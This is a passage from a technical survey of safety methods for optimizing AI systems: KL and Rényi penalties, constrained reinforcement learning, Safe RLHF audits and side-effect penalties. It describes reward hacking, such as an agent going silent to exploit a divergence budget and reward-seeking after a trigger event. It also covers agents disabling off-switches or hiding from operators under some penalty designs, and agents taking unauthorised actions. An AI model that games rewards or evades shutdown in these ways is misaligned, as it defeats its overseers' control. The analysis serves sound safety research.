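That is too pessimistic, since later work gets results for particular kinds of dependence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and models optimization as selecting outcomes whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If goal and error are jointly Gaussian and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still grows without limit as the threshold rises. The paper also constructs a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values tend to accompany low values of the goal. Selection then drives the goal from its average of 1 down to its minimum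 of 0, which is worse than not optimizing at all.

### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. On random strings of tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly Gaussian and Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed. Because sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Such a search covers a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the error is light-tailed.

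Later results are mixed, partly because they measure different things. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a model, under a KL penalty, to attack a newer reward model with token strings that need not mean anything. The scores developed a fatter upper tail than a normal distribution has. A tail can be fatter than that without being heavy, and this result describes the policy after training, whereas the theorems concern the base policy.

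*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails from light to heavy across 500 prompts. However, it rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and calls tails "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum, so its finding does not apply to unlimited errors. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates mislead. Toxicity scores for four language models at first gave estimates equivalent to tail indices of about 0.8 to 1.1, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. After a transformation that spreads the scores over the entire real line, the tails were light.

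This evidence does not show a heavy tail in ordinary use, but it covers only models that grade text. Kwa and colleagues expect heavier tails when the reward depends on events in the world. For example, a trading system might be rewarded for its profits, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

### Other divergences and bounded scores

KL is one member of a family. The *Rényi divergence* of order s is

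D_s(P ‖ Q) = log[Σ Q(a) × (P(a)/Q(a))^s] / (s − 1).

It approaches KL as s approaches 1 and the logarithm of the largest ratio as s goes to infinity, so the family runs from the KL penalty to the density-ratio cap. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. The hundredfold rise in the chance of catastrophe looks very different along the way:

| Order | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.00036 |
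| 2 | 0.0098 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| Infinite | 4.6 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits the average reward if, under the trusted policy, the chance of the reward exceeding x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This condition covers some heavy tails but no power laws. For a power law with tail index a, Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound when the order is above a/(a − 1), and below that order the construction by Kwa and colleagues works again. The order must therefore exceed 3 for an index of 1.5, and 11 for an index of 1.1. A designer who doesn't know the index can be sure only of a cap on the density ratio, which requires only a finite mean.

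In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed scores, Zhang and colleagues found that a stronger reward model's rating of the responses rose and then collapsed under KL, but levelled off under orders 2 to 10. Because they used the same β throughout, and a higher order never gives a smaller divergence, some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall.

The divergence of order 2 is equivalent to the chi-squared divergence, which several alternatives to KL use. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds it to training on a fixed set of human preferences and proves a guarantee against over-optimization. Hsu and colleagues move between KL and chi-squared for each prompt, depending on the estimated tail. For harms with a power-law tail, chi-squared limits the mean harm only if the variance is finite.

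Bounding the score is simpler. The policy that maximizes score minus β × KL multiplies each base probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. If all scores lie within a range of width R, no action can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the penalty caps the density ratio. With R = 1, the cap is about 100 for a β of 0.22 and about 22,000 for a β of 0.1. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, because a trading system with clipped rewards receives the same reward for every loss past the clipping point, however large.

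Another approach is to correct the reward model instead of penalising divergence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one. The comparison used win rates, which measure typical quality and would barely change if one response in a million were harmful.

### When the base policy is an imitation

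So far the base policy has been the trusted policy, but in practice the base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose human operators never cause a catastrophe, but a model of them assigns a one-in-a-million chance to one. The operators' divergence from the model is then only 0.000001 nats, so the model imitates them very closely. A policy that causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 runs has a divergence of only 0.00036 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the operators.

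Their main theorem quantifies this for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some event first occurs, and reward-seeking from then on. The variant's program is longer by roughly the number of bits needed to specify the event, the reward and a target level of reward. If that takes 20 bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−20), or about one millionth, of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the imitator has to reserve that share of its predictions for reward-seeking. A policy that pursues reward after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, over its whole lifetime.

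More data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Using a different divergence doesn't help, because the argument limits every probability ratio to 2^20. It therefore applies equally to Rényi divergences of any order and to a quantilizer with q below one in a million.

Cohen and colleagues tested a weaker version of this with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also served as the base policy. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the reward from a good enough strategy far outweighed it, so they instead limited the agent's divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

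With a total divergence budget of 20 nats, the teaching agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has become a pattern. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the agent's in 89% of pairs at 20 nats and 85% at 10. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty responses, so a low divergence per token is little reassurance.

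A budget of 10 nats lets a policy do with certainty anything that the base model would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian, and silence is an annoyance rather than a disaster. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour unlike a human's, but not the claim that the new behaviour would earn near-maximal reward.

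The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true model, no action gets more probability than the trusted policy gives it, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the trusted policy. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. It would also fix only the errors in imitation. A finite KL budget would then rule out a catastrophe that the operators never cause, but if they cause one in every million runs, a budget of 10 nats would still allow a 76% chance of catastrophe.

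## Constraining average cost in reinforcement learning

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far a system departs from a trusted policy. A designer who can measure harm, or train a model to predict it, can instead limit average cost directly, without a trusted policy. Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning take this approach.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. At each step t the agent receives a reward r_t and incurs a non-negative cost c_t, and both depend on its current state and action. In the usual definition, which Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, also use, the agent looks for the policy that maximizes

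E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ b.

Here b is the budget, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count less.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, derives a formula that shows why this constraint ignores how the cost is spread over runs. Let ν(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Then

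expected cost = Σ ν(s, a) × c(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The formula is linear in the shares, and the shares do not indicate which run a visit belonged to. A hundred runs that each hit a hazard once have the same shares, apart from discounting, as one run that hits it a hundred times and 99 runs that never hit it.

### Mixing a safe policy with a dangerous one

If an agent alternates between two policies, its expected reward and expected cost are averages of theirs, weighted by how often it uses each. Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 10 per run and does no harm, while a reckless one earns 20 but in one run in 10,000 causes a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000,000. The reckless policy's expected cost is then 100 per run. If expected cost may not exceed 2 per run, the best combination uses the reckless policy in 2% of runs. On average, it earns 10.2 per run and causes two catastrophes per million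 runs, the most that the limit allows.

If none of the best unconstrained policies meets the cost budget, the optimal policy usually has to randomize. The shares of time an agent can spend on each state-action pair form a polyhedron whose corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Without a budget, some corner is optimal. A budget cuts through the polyhedron and creates new corners on the edges between policies that meet it and policies that exceed it. When the original optimum is excluded, the new one usually lies at one of these new corners, which represent randomized policies.

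The blog post shows that requiring a deterministic policy can sacrifice as much as the full gap between the best and worst policies. It also concedes that randomization is hard to justify to the people affected. For example, an operator would have to explain that a car drove recklessly because the optimal policy does so one time in fifty.

### How the multiplier works

Large problems have too many states for an exact solution, so developers usually turn the budget into a price. The *Lagrangian* is

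expected reward − λ × (expected cost − b),

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning methods can then train on the adjusted reward r − λc. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to adjust the price. The agent acts for a while at the current λ, and the algorithm then sets

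new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average cost − b)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the average is over budget and falls while it is under.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) limits the predicted average cost at each update instead of adjusting a penalty weight on cost throughout training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each update uses linear estimates of how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost. The algorithm picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted average cost within the limit and the new policy within a small KL divergence of the current one.

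As Tetteh and Fleming point out, costs affect the multiplier λ only through the difference between their average and the budget. With a budget of 2, λ stays the same in both versions of the running example, even though the version without faults is twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

In practice, the average comes from a batch of runs, which rarely contains a catastrophe. In the running example, with 1,000 runs per batch, about 999 batches in 1,000 have an average cost of about 1. This is half the budget, so λ falls to zero, and the agent then trains on reward alone. When a catastrophe occurs, the batch average jumps to about 1,001 and λ rises by 999η, but only after the harm has happened.

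Even with perfect estimates, no fixed multiplier yields the 2% mixture. At λ = 0.1, the cautious and reckless policies are both worth 10, excluding the constant term. Just below that value, the best policy is to be reckless in every run, and just above it, to be cautious in every run. The multiplier rises by 98η after a reckless round and falls by 2η after a cautious one, so training settles into about 49 cautious rounds for each reckless one. The average cost over all rounds meets the budget, but the policy from any single round is either always reckless or always cautious.

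Many convergence theorems therefore cover only a mixture of all the policies that training produced, which a developer deploys by drawing one policy at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that the drawn policy may violate the constraint badly. In the example, the developer has a 2% chance of drawing a policy whose expected cost is 50 times the budget. Practitioners usually deploy the final policy instead, which those theorems don't cover.

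*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces the oscillation to the multiplier, which accumulates past violations as a badly tuned controller does. Hou and colleagues use a multiplier that also responds to the current violation and to how fast it is changing. Lu and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the violation and prove that the final policy then nearly achieves the best reward and nearly meets the budget. Their method removed the oscillation in a small grid world. These methods enforce the limit on average cost more reliably, but they still treat two systems with the same average cost alike.

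Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier after deployment. They prove that the long-run average cost then meets the budget with probability one, while reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between a single cost and the budget. Rare catastrophes make B very large. If B is about 1,000,000, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 requires a step size of at most 2 × 10⁻¹². At that step size, a multiplier that starts at zero would reach 0.1 only after about 50,000 catastrophes. The main proof also assumes that the costs in each round fairly represent the current policy. This assumption fails once the system enters a trap, because every later policy has to start inside it.

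### What discounting does to late harm

At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm at step 500 counts for only 0.0066 of its size. If a catastrophe costs 1,000,000 and nothing else costs anything, a discounted budget of 2 allows the following:

| Step of the catastrophe | Weight | Discounted cost | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 366,000 | 1 in 183,000 |
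| 500 | 0.0066 | 6,570 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 43 | 1 in 22 |

From step 1,306 onwards, the budget allows a certain catastrophe.

Practical algorithms usually discount costs from the step when the agent acts, not from the start of the run. A harm at step 500 then counts almost fully against the action at step 499, but hardly at all against a mistake at step 0 that made it unavoidable. This matters most for irreversible harm, where the mistake that causes the damage may come long before it.

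A discount factor of 0.999 raises the weight of a cost at step 500 to 0.61. For runs of fixed length, the designer can also add up costs without discounting. Either way, the test should match the intended budget. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming examined train their value functions on discounted costs, but the evaluation budget applies to undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps.

### Safe RLHF

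*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the same constraint to language models. Human annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost score is positive for responses the model classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as harmless.

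The original goal was for every response to have a cost score of at most zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, the method instead limits the average score, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Training adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the scores. Over the three rounds, the share of responses that annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights on the cost score. *BeaverTails* (2023), which applied the method earlier, also reports a downward shift in the distribution of scores on adversarial prompts. Constraining an average can therefore greatly reduce harm when harmful responses are common.

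The score is not a cost in the sense defined at the start, because it can be negative. Responses with negative scores can therefore offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response scores −10 and another 5, so the average is below zero although the second response is unsafe. If every response had one of these two scores, two-thirds could be unsafe and the average would still be zero. Markov's inequality does not apply, because it requires a cost that is never negative.

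Peng and colleagues measured this effect on two models trained with Safe RLHF. The one based on Alpaca-7B averaged −12.50, far below a limit of zero, but 9.4% of its responses scored above zero. The one based on Llama3.2-3B averaged −6.92, with 23.3% of responses above zero. These shares can't be compared with the 2.45% above because the prompts and judges differ.

They propose counting every negative score as zero, so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. A cost that is never negative averages zero only if harm has probability zero, so a budget of zero on this corrected score is equivalent to the original goal. Training only approximates this goal. It clearly reduced the share of unsafe responses, to 3.9% and 8.5%, but does not guarantee safety.

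The score is also a weak measure of how severe a harm is. Dai and colleagues fit it partly so that the logistic function converts it into the probability that a response is harmful. A score of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, whether the response is an insult or working instructions for a weapon. Training on comparisons between responses adds some information about severity, but it does not make the score proportional to severity. The cost model also makes mistakes, and the version trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly.

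*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its constraint on average cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that Safe RLHF limits only the average, and propose constraining the whole cost distribution instead.

### The audit of standard algorithms

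In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs for policies trained with constraints on average cost. They tested CPO, the related method FOCOPS, and three algorithms that add a Lagrange multiplier to the standard training methods PPO, TRPO and SAC. The tasks were three navigation problems from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots that must avoid hazards. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten, which estimates CVaR at a tail mass of 0.1.

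In the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The table lists some of these, along with two results from a second set of tasks. The last column is the worst tenth's share of total cost, calculated from the reported averages.

| Algorithm and task | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
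| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 8 | 76 | 95% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Ant | 2.9 | 6.1 | 21% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that a policy can meet a constraint on mean cost and still have a bad tail. CPO on PointGoal1 had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth averaged 139. SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 had a mean cost of 8, but its worst tenth averaged 76, three times the budget. Neither policy did its task well. CPO's return was 2.9 on a task where other algorithms reached about 25, and SAC-Lagrangian's was about zero.

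The headline range is weaker evidence for this point, because eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the budget on average. Training failed to enforce the mean constraint in those cases, so a high tail is unsurprising. The result on Ant, a walking task, shows that the tail can be safe under a mean constraint. Tetteh and Fleming also tried tail-aware constraints, but these did not succeed on the navigation tasks.

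The audit's results also warrant caution because most figures average three training runs, and each run's estimate of the tail comes from ten episodes. The evaluation also replaced each policy's random choice of action with its mean action, although the theory often calls for randomization, so the tested behaviour may differ from what training constrained. The most important limitation is that the costs are counts of simulated violations, which cannot exceed a fixed maximum in 1,000 steps, and a robot that enters a hazard can drive out again. The audit shows that costs can concentrate in a few episodes under mild conditions, but it does not test heavy-tailed or irreversible harm.

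### When an average is enough

Constraints on the mean are popular because they are often tractable and work with existing methods. For a known CMDP with finitely many states and actions, linear programming can find the optimal policy. The same blog post explains that checking whether any policy meets the constraints normally takes polynomial time if all the constraints share one discount factor. The problem becomes NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic, or if there are many constraints with different discount factors. For larger problems, the Lagrangian method lets developers reuse ordinary reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues note that the theory behind this method is likely to fail for constraints on every response.

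An average is also easy to estimate if no single run dominates it. The faults in the running example cost 100 in 1% of runs, so their average cost is 1 per run, with a standard deviation of about 10. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.1 takes 10,000 runs. With the catastrophe included, the standard deviation is about 1,000, and the same precision takes about 100 million runs.

For frequent, small and repairable harms, the average is close to what the operator will pay. A million runs have a total fault cost of 1,000,000, give or take 1%, and a repair budget can cover that. Energy use is similar. Lu and colleagues give the example of a wireless network that must deliver data quickly without using too much power, where the next hour can make up for a bad one. The operator can also leave a margin. Since cost is never negative, the average over the worst tenth of runs is at most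 ten times the mean, so a true mean of 2.5 or less keeps that average within 25.

A smaller margin is sometimes enough. In single training runs on two locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming brought SAC-Lagrangian's worst tenth within the budget of 25 by training with a mean target of 10 or 5. But for the worst run in a million, the factor of ten becomes a factor of a million, and few useful systems could meet a budget that small.

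### How to spot the failure

An auditor needs the undiscounted cost of every episode, run with the exact policy that will be deployed, including any randomization. The ratio of CVaR to the mean is a simple first check. At a tail mass of 0.1, it lies between 1, when all episodes cost the same, and 10, when the worst tenth accounts for all the cost. The ratio was 9.5 for SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 and is exactly 10 in the running example. The share of episodes within budget is a poor substitute. One of Tetteh and Fleming's policies stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, yet the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 116. For a signed score like the one in Safe RLHF, the auditor should count the positive scores separately.

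The training log also helps the auditor. If λ was zero at the end of training, the constraint had no effect on the last updates, and the auditor should ask whether the system was safe or the data contained no harm. If costs vary widely between saved policies, the final one may be within budget by luck. A return near zero suggests that the agent keeps its cost down by not doing the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adjusting, so a physical system often needs separate safeguards during training as well as in use.

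None of these checks can detect a harm that does not appear in the data. Even the running example's ordinary faults have a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 100 episodes.

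## Penalising side effects

A limit on average cost covers only the harms that somebody has listed or trained a model to recognise. Penalties on side effects don't require anyone to identify the harms in advance. They discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires, in the hope that smaller changes do less harm. Current systems do cause unwanted side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and in 15.2% of runs the agent took an unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person. The share was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal.

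### Goal minus weighted impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

objective = goal − λ × impact,

where λ is a fixed positive weight. They want the goal to have a maximum that is fairly easy to approach, so that no achievement is valuable enough to pay for an enormous impact. The impact term is supposed to have no maximum.

Measuring impact requires a *baseline*, the state to compare the actual one with, and a *deviation measure*, which turns the difference into a number. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested combinations of the two in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The first two baselines in this table led to bad behaviour in these tests. The third problem comes from a worked example in a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering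 Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

| Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase from the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action (*stepwise inaction*) | After opening a door, it has no reason to close it before the wind breaks a vase |

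Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car on a highway will probably crash if the system driving it does nothing.

The simplest deviation measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But breaking one vase rules that out as surely as breaking a hundred, so both receive the same penalty. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

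impact = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

Here R(x, s) is the reachability of s from x, defined as the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for reaching s, where N is the number of steps taken and γ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 1, reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching s, so it ignores delays.

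*Attainable utility preservation* looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each of these, Q_i(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and from then on pursues auxiliary reward i as well as it can. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

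penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale.

Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The absolute value penalises gains as well as losses. If only losses were penalised, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, since hiding only increases what it can achieve.

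### What the gridworlds showed

In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took a slightly longer route that left the box movable. Agents using the simple measure pushed it into the corner, because neither route allowed a return to the starting state.

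Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds to test whether an agent would wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or stop a pallet that was already moving. Their full method passed all five tests. Relative reachability in its original form disabled the off-switch and put the vase back. A version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only decreases also disabled the switch, which supports the argument for the absolute value. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent cautious, so the designer did not need to guess which goals would matter.

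The experiments are good evidence that a general penalty can prevent side effects nobody listed. But in all of them, harm follows reliably from particular actions, so none of the agents had to decide whether to accept a small chance of a disaster. The reachability code also assumes a deterministic environment.

### What a small chance costs

An agent that maximises expected reward minus expected penalty treats a 0.1% chance of an impact of 1 as an impact of 0.001. It will take that chance for any expected reward above 0.001λ. The expected-cost constraints in the previous section trade off probability and size in the same way, but they let the designer assign a catastrophe a very large cost. Relative reachability cannot exceed 1, however bad the outcome, and under attainable utility preservation with positive auxiliary rewards, losing every option incurs a penalty of exactly λ.

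This ceiling matters in the running example. Suppose an ordinary fault makes 1% of states unreachable and a catastrophe makes nearly all of them unreachable. The expected impact per run is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 from faults and 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001 from catastrophes. Catastrophes account for half of the expected cost but only 1% of the expected penalty. Removing all faults while doubling the chance of catastrophe leaves the expected cost at 2 but cuts the expected penalty from 0.000101 to 0.000002. The penalty would therefore give the agent a reason to make this change, even though it doesn't affect the mean cost. A larger λ doesn't help, because it multiplies the penalties for faults and catastrophes by the same factor.

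A ceiling on the penalty keeps its average finite even when the harm has an infinite mean, because all disasters beyond a certain size receive the same penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an unlimited penalty, but their first concrete measure of impact is bounded. They describe the world by billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and define impact as the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. This difference can't exceed 1. If the AI takes over the world with probability 0.1% and otherwise changes nothing, the measured impact is at most 0.001.

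### Averages inside the measure

Attainable utility preservation also averages at an earlier stage, because a Q-value is an average over everything that might follow an action. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, with a Q-value of 100 if the agent does nothing. (With the default settings of Turner and colleagues, Q-values can go up to 250.) If an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying all options, its Q-value is 0.999 × 100 = 99.9. The penalty is 0.1, which becomes 0.001 when divided by the scale of 100. If an action is equally likely to double the value or reduce it to zero, its Q-value is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100, and the penalty is zero.

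Only the second result depends on averaging before comparing. In the first case, scoring each outcome separately and then averaging would also give 0.001. In the second, a possible gain cancels a possible loss before the formula takes the absolute value.

A very small gain can offset a rare catastrophe in the average. If an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying all options but otherwise raises the value from 100 to 100.1, the average is still about 100 and the penalty is almost zero. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, an improvement of one part in a million in all other cases is enough.

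With many auxiliary rewards, a gamble avoids the penalty only if it leaves each one's average value unchanged. This is unlikely with 30 random rewards unless the gamble concerns something they all depend on. Staking the agent's whole budget on a coin flip comes close to such a gamble, because money helps with almost any goal.

Recent work has kept this feature. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the method to agents that are unsure what state the world is in. This version averages each auxiliary value over the agent's beliefs before and after the action, then takes the absolute difference between the two averages. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses changes in Q-values but counts only decreases.

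### Scoring outcomes instead

Relative reachability partly avoids this problem because it scores the state that actually results. If a coin flip destroys the agent's options, the agent receives the full penalty, which isn't reduced by what it would have gained had the coin landed the other way. But reachability is averaged over future chance events. If the agent arms a device that may explode an hour later, the next state is the same whether or not the device eventually explodes, so gains can cancel losses again. When the device does explode, the stepwise baseline adds no penalty, because by then the explosion would have happened even if the agent had done nothing.

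The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues puts the comparison inside the average. It rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, and the reward for each task is the expected value of

γ^max(N, N′),

where N is the number of steps the agent would need from its current state and N′ is the number a reference agent would need if it had done nothing so far. The agent gains nothing by being faster than the reference agent. If the reference agent needs ten steps, and a gamble leaves the agent needing either one step or forever, the agent gets the reference agent's reward half the time and nothing otherwise. It therefore loses half the reward by gambling.

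In gridworlds, an exact version of this method caused no side effects in the four environments small enough for it to run. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. None of these tests involved gambles, so they don't show how the method handles a rare disaster.

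Scoring outcomes can penalise an agent for random events it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent standing still in a room where, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. If the person breaks the vase in the real run but not in the baseline run, the agent incurs a penalty for the person's accident. They would prefer the same random events to occur in both runs, for example by using the same random seed, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments with chaotic dynamics, uses the whole distribution of possible inaction states as its baseline.

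Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, which averages out disturbances the agent did not cause. Armstrong and Levinstein had already argued for judging impact in advance. In their example, an AI serves apricots at breakfast to a capricious voter, and the apricots sway the vote that decides a very close election. They think this should count as a low impact, since many other trivial events could have had the same effect. But comparing probabilities also shrinks the penalty for an action that risks a rare catastrophe, and switching to KL divergence would not help, because a rare catastrophe barely changes it either.

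### Irreversible change under uncertainty

Side-effect penalties were designed to discourage irreversible change, which is the kind of harm that an ordinary cost function handles badly. They do this when the agent knows what its actions will do. For example, an agent that can predict that pushing a box into a corner will permanently remove options takes another route.

Uncertainty weakens the reply, because the same λ applies to both necessary changes and gambles. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires irreversibly breaking eggs. Suppose breaking the eggs puts 0.1% of states permanently out of reach, while a shortcut has a 0.1% chance of starting a fire that puts all of them permanently out of reach. Both have an expected impact of 0.001. If they bring the same reward, any λ that rules out the shortcut also rules out the omelette.

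In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Deterring an agent from taking a 0.1% chance of total loss to gain that reward would require a penalty weight λ of at least 1,000, but the agent stops completing its task once λ exceeds 1. This is partly an artefact of the test, because reaching the goal ends the episode and removes all other options. However, real tasks also require some permanent changes, and a λ of 1,000 would impose a penalty of 1 for a change of only 0.1%.

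Designers often set λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down may take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. If the danger is a one-in-a-thousand fire, a short trial will probably not reveal that λ has become too low.

### Possible repairs

One repair is to compare each outcome with the baseline first and average the absolute changes afterwards. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, include a measure of this form in their review: the expected value of the largest change in any feature of the world. Another is to average only the worst fraction of outcomes, which is the CVaR of the impact. For a single auxiliary value, the scaled penalties are:

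| Action | Published formula | Average absolute change | Average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% chance of losing everything | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Equal chances of doubling and losing everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% chance of losing everything, otherwise a gain of 0.1% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

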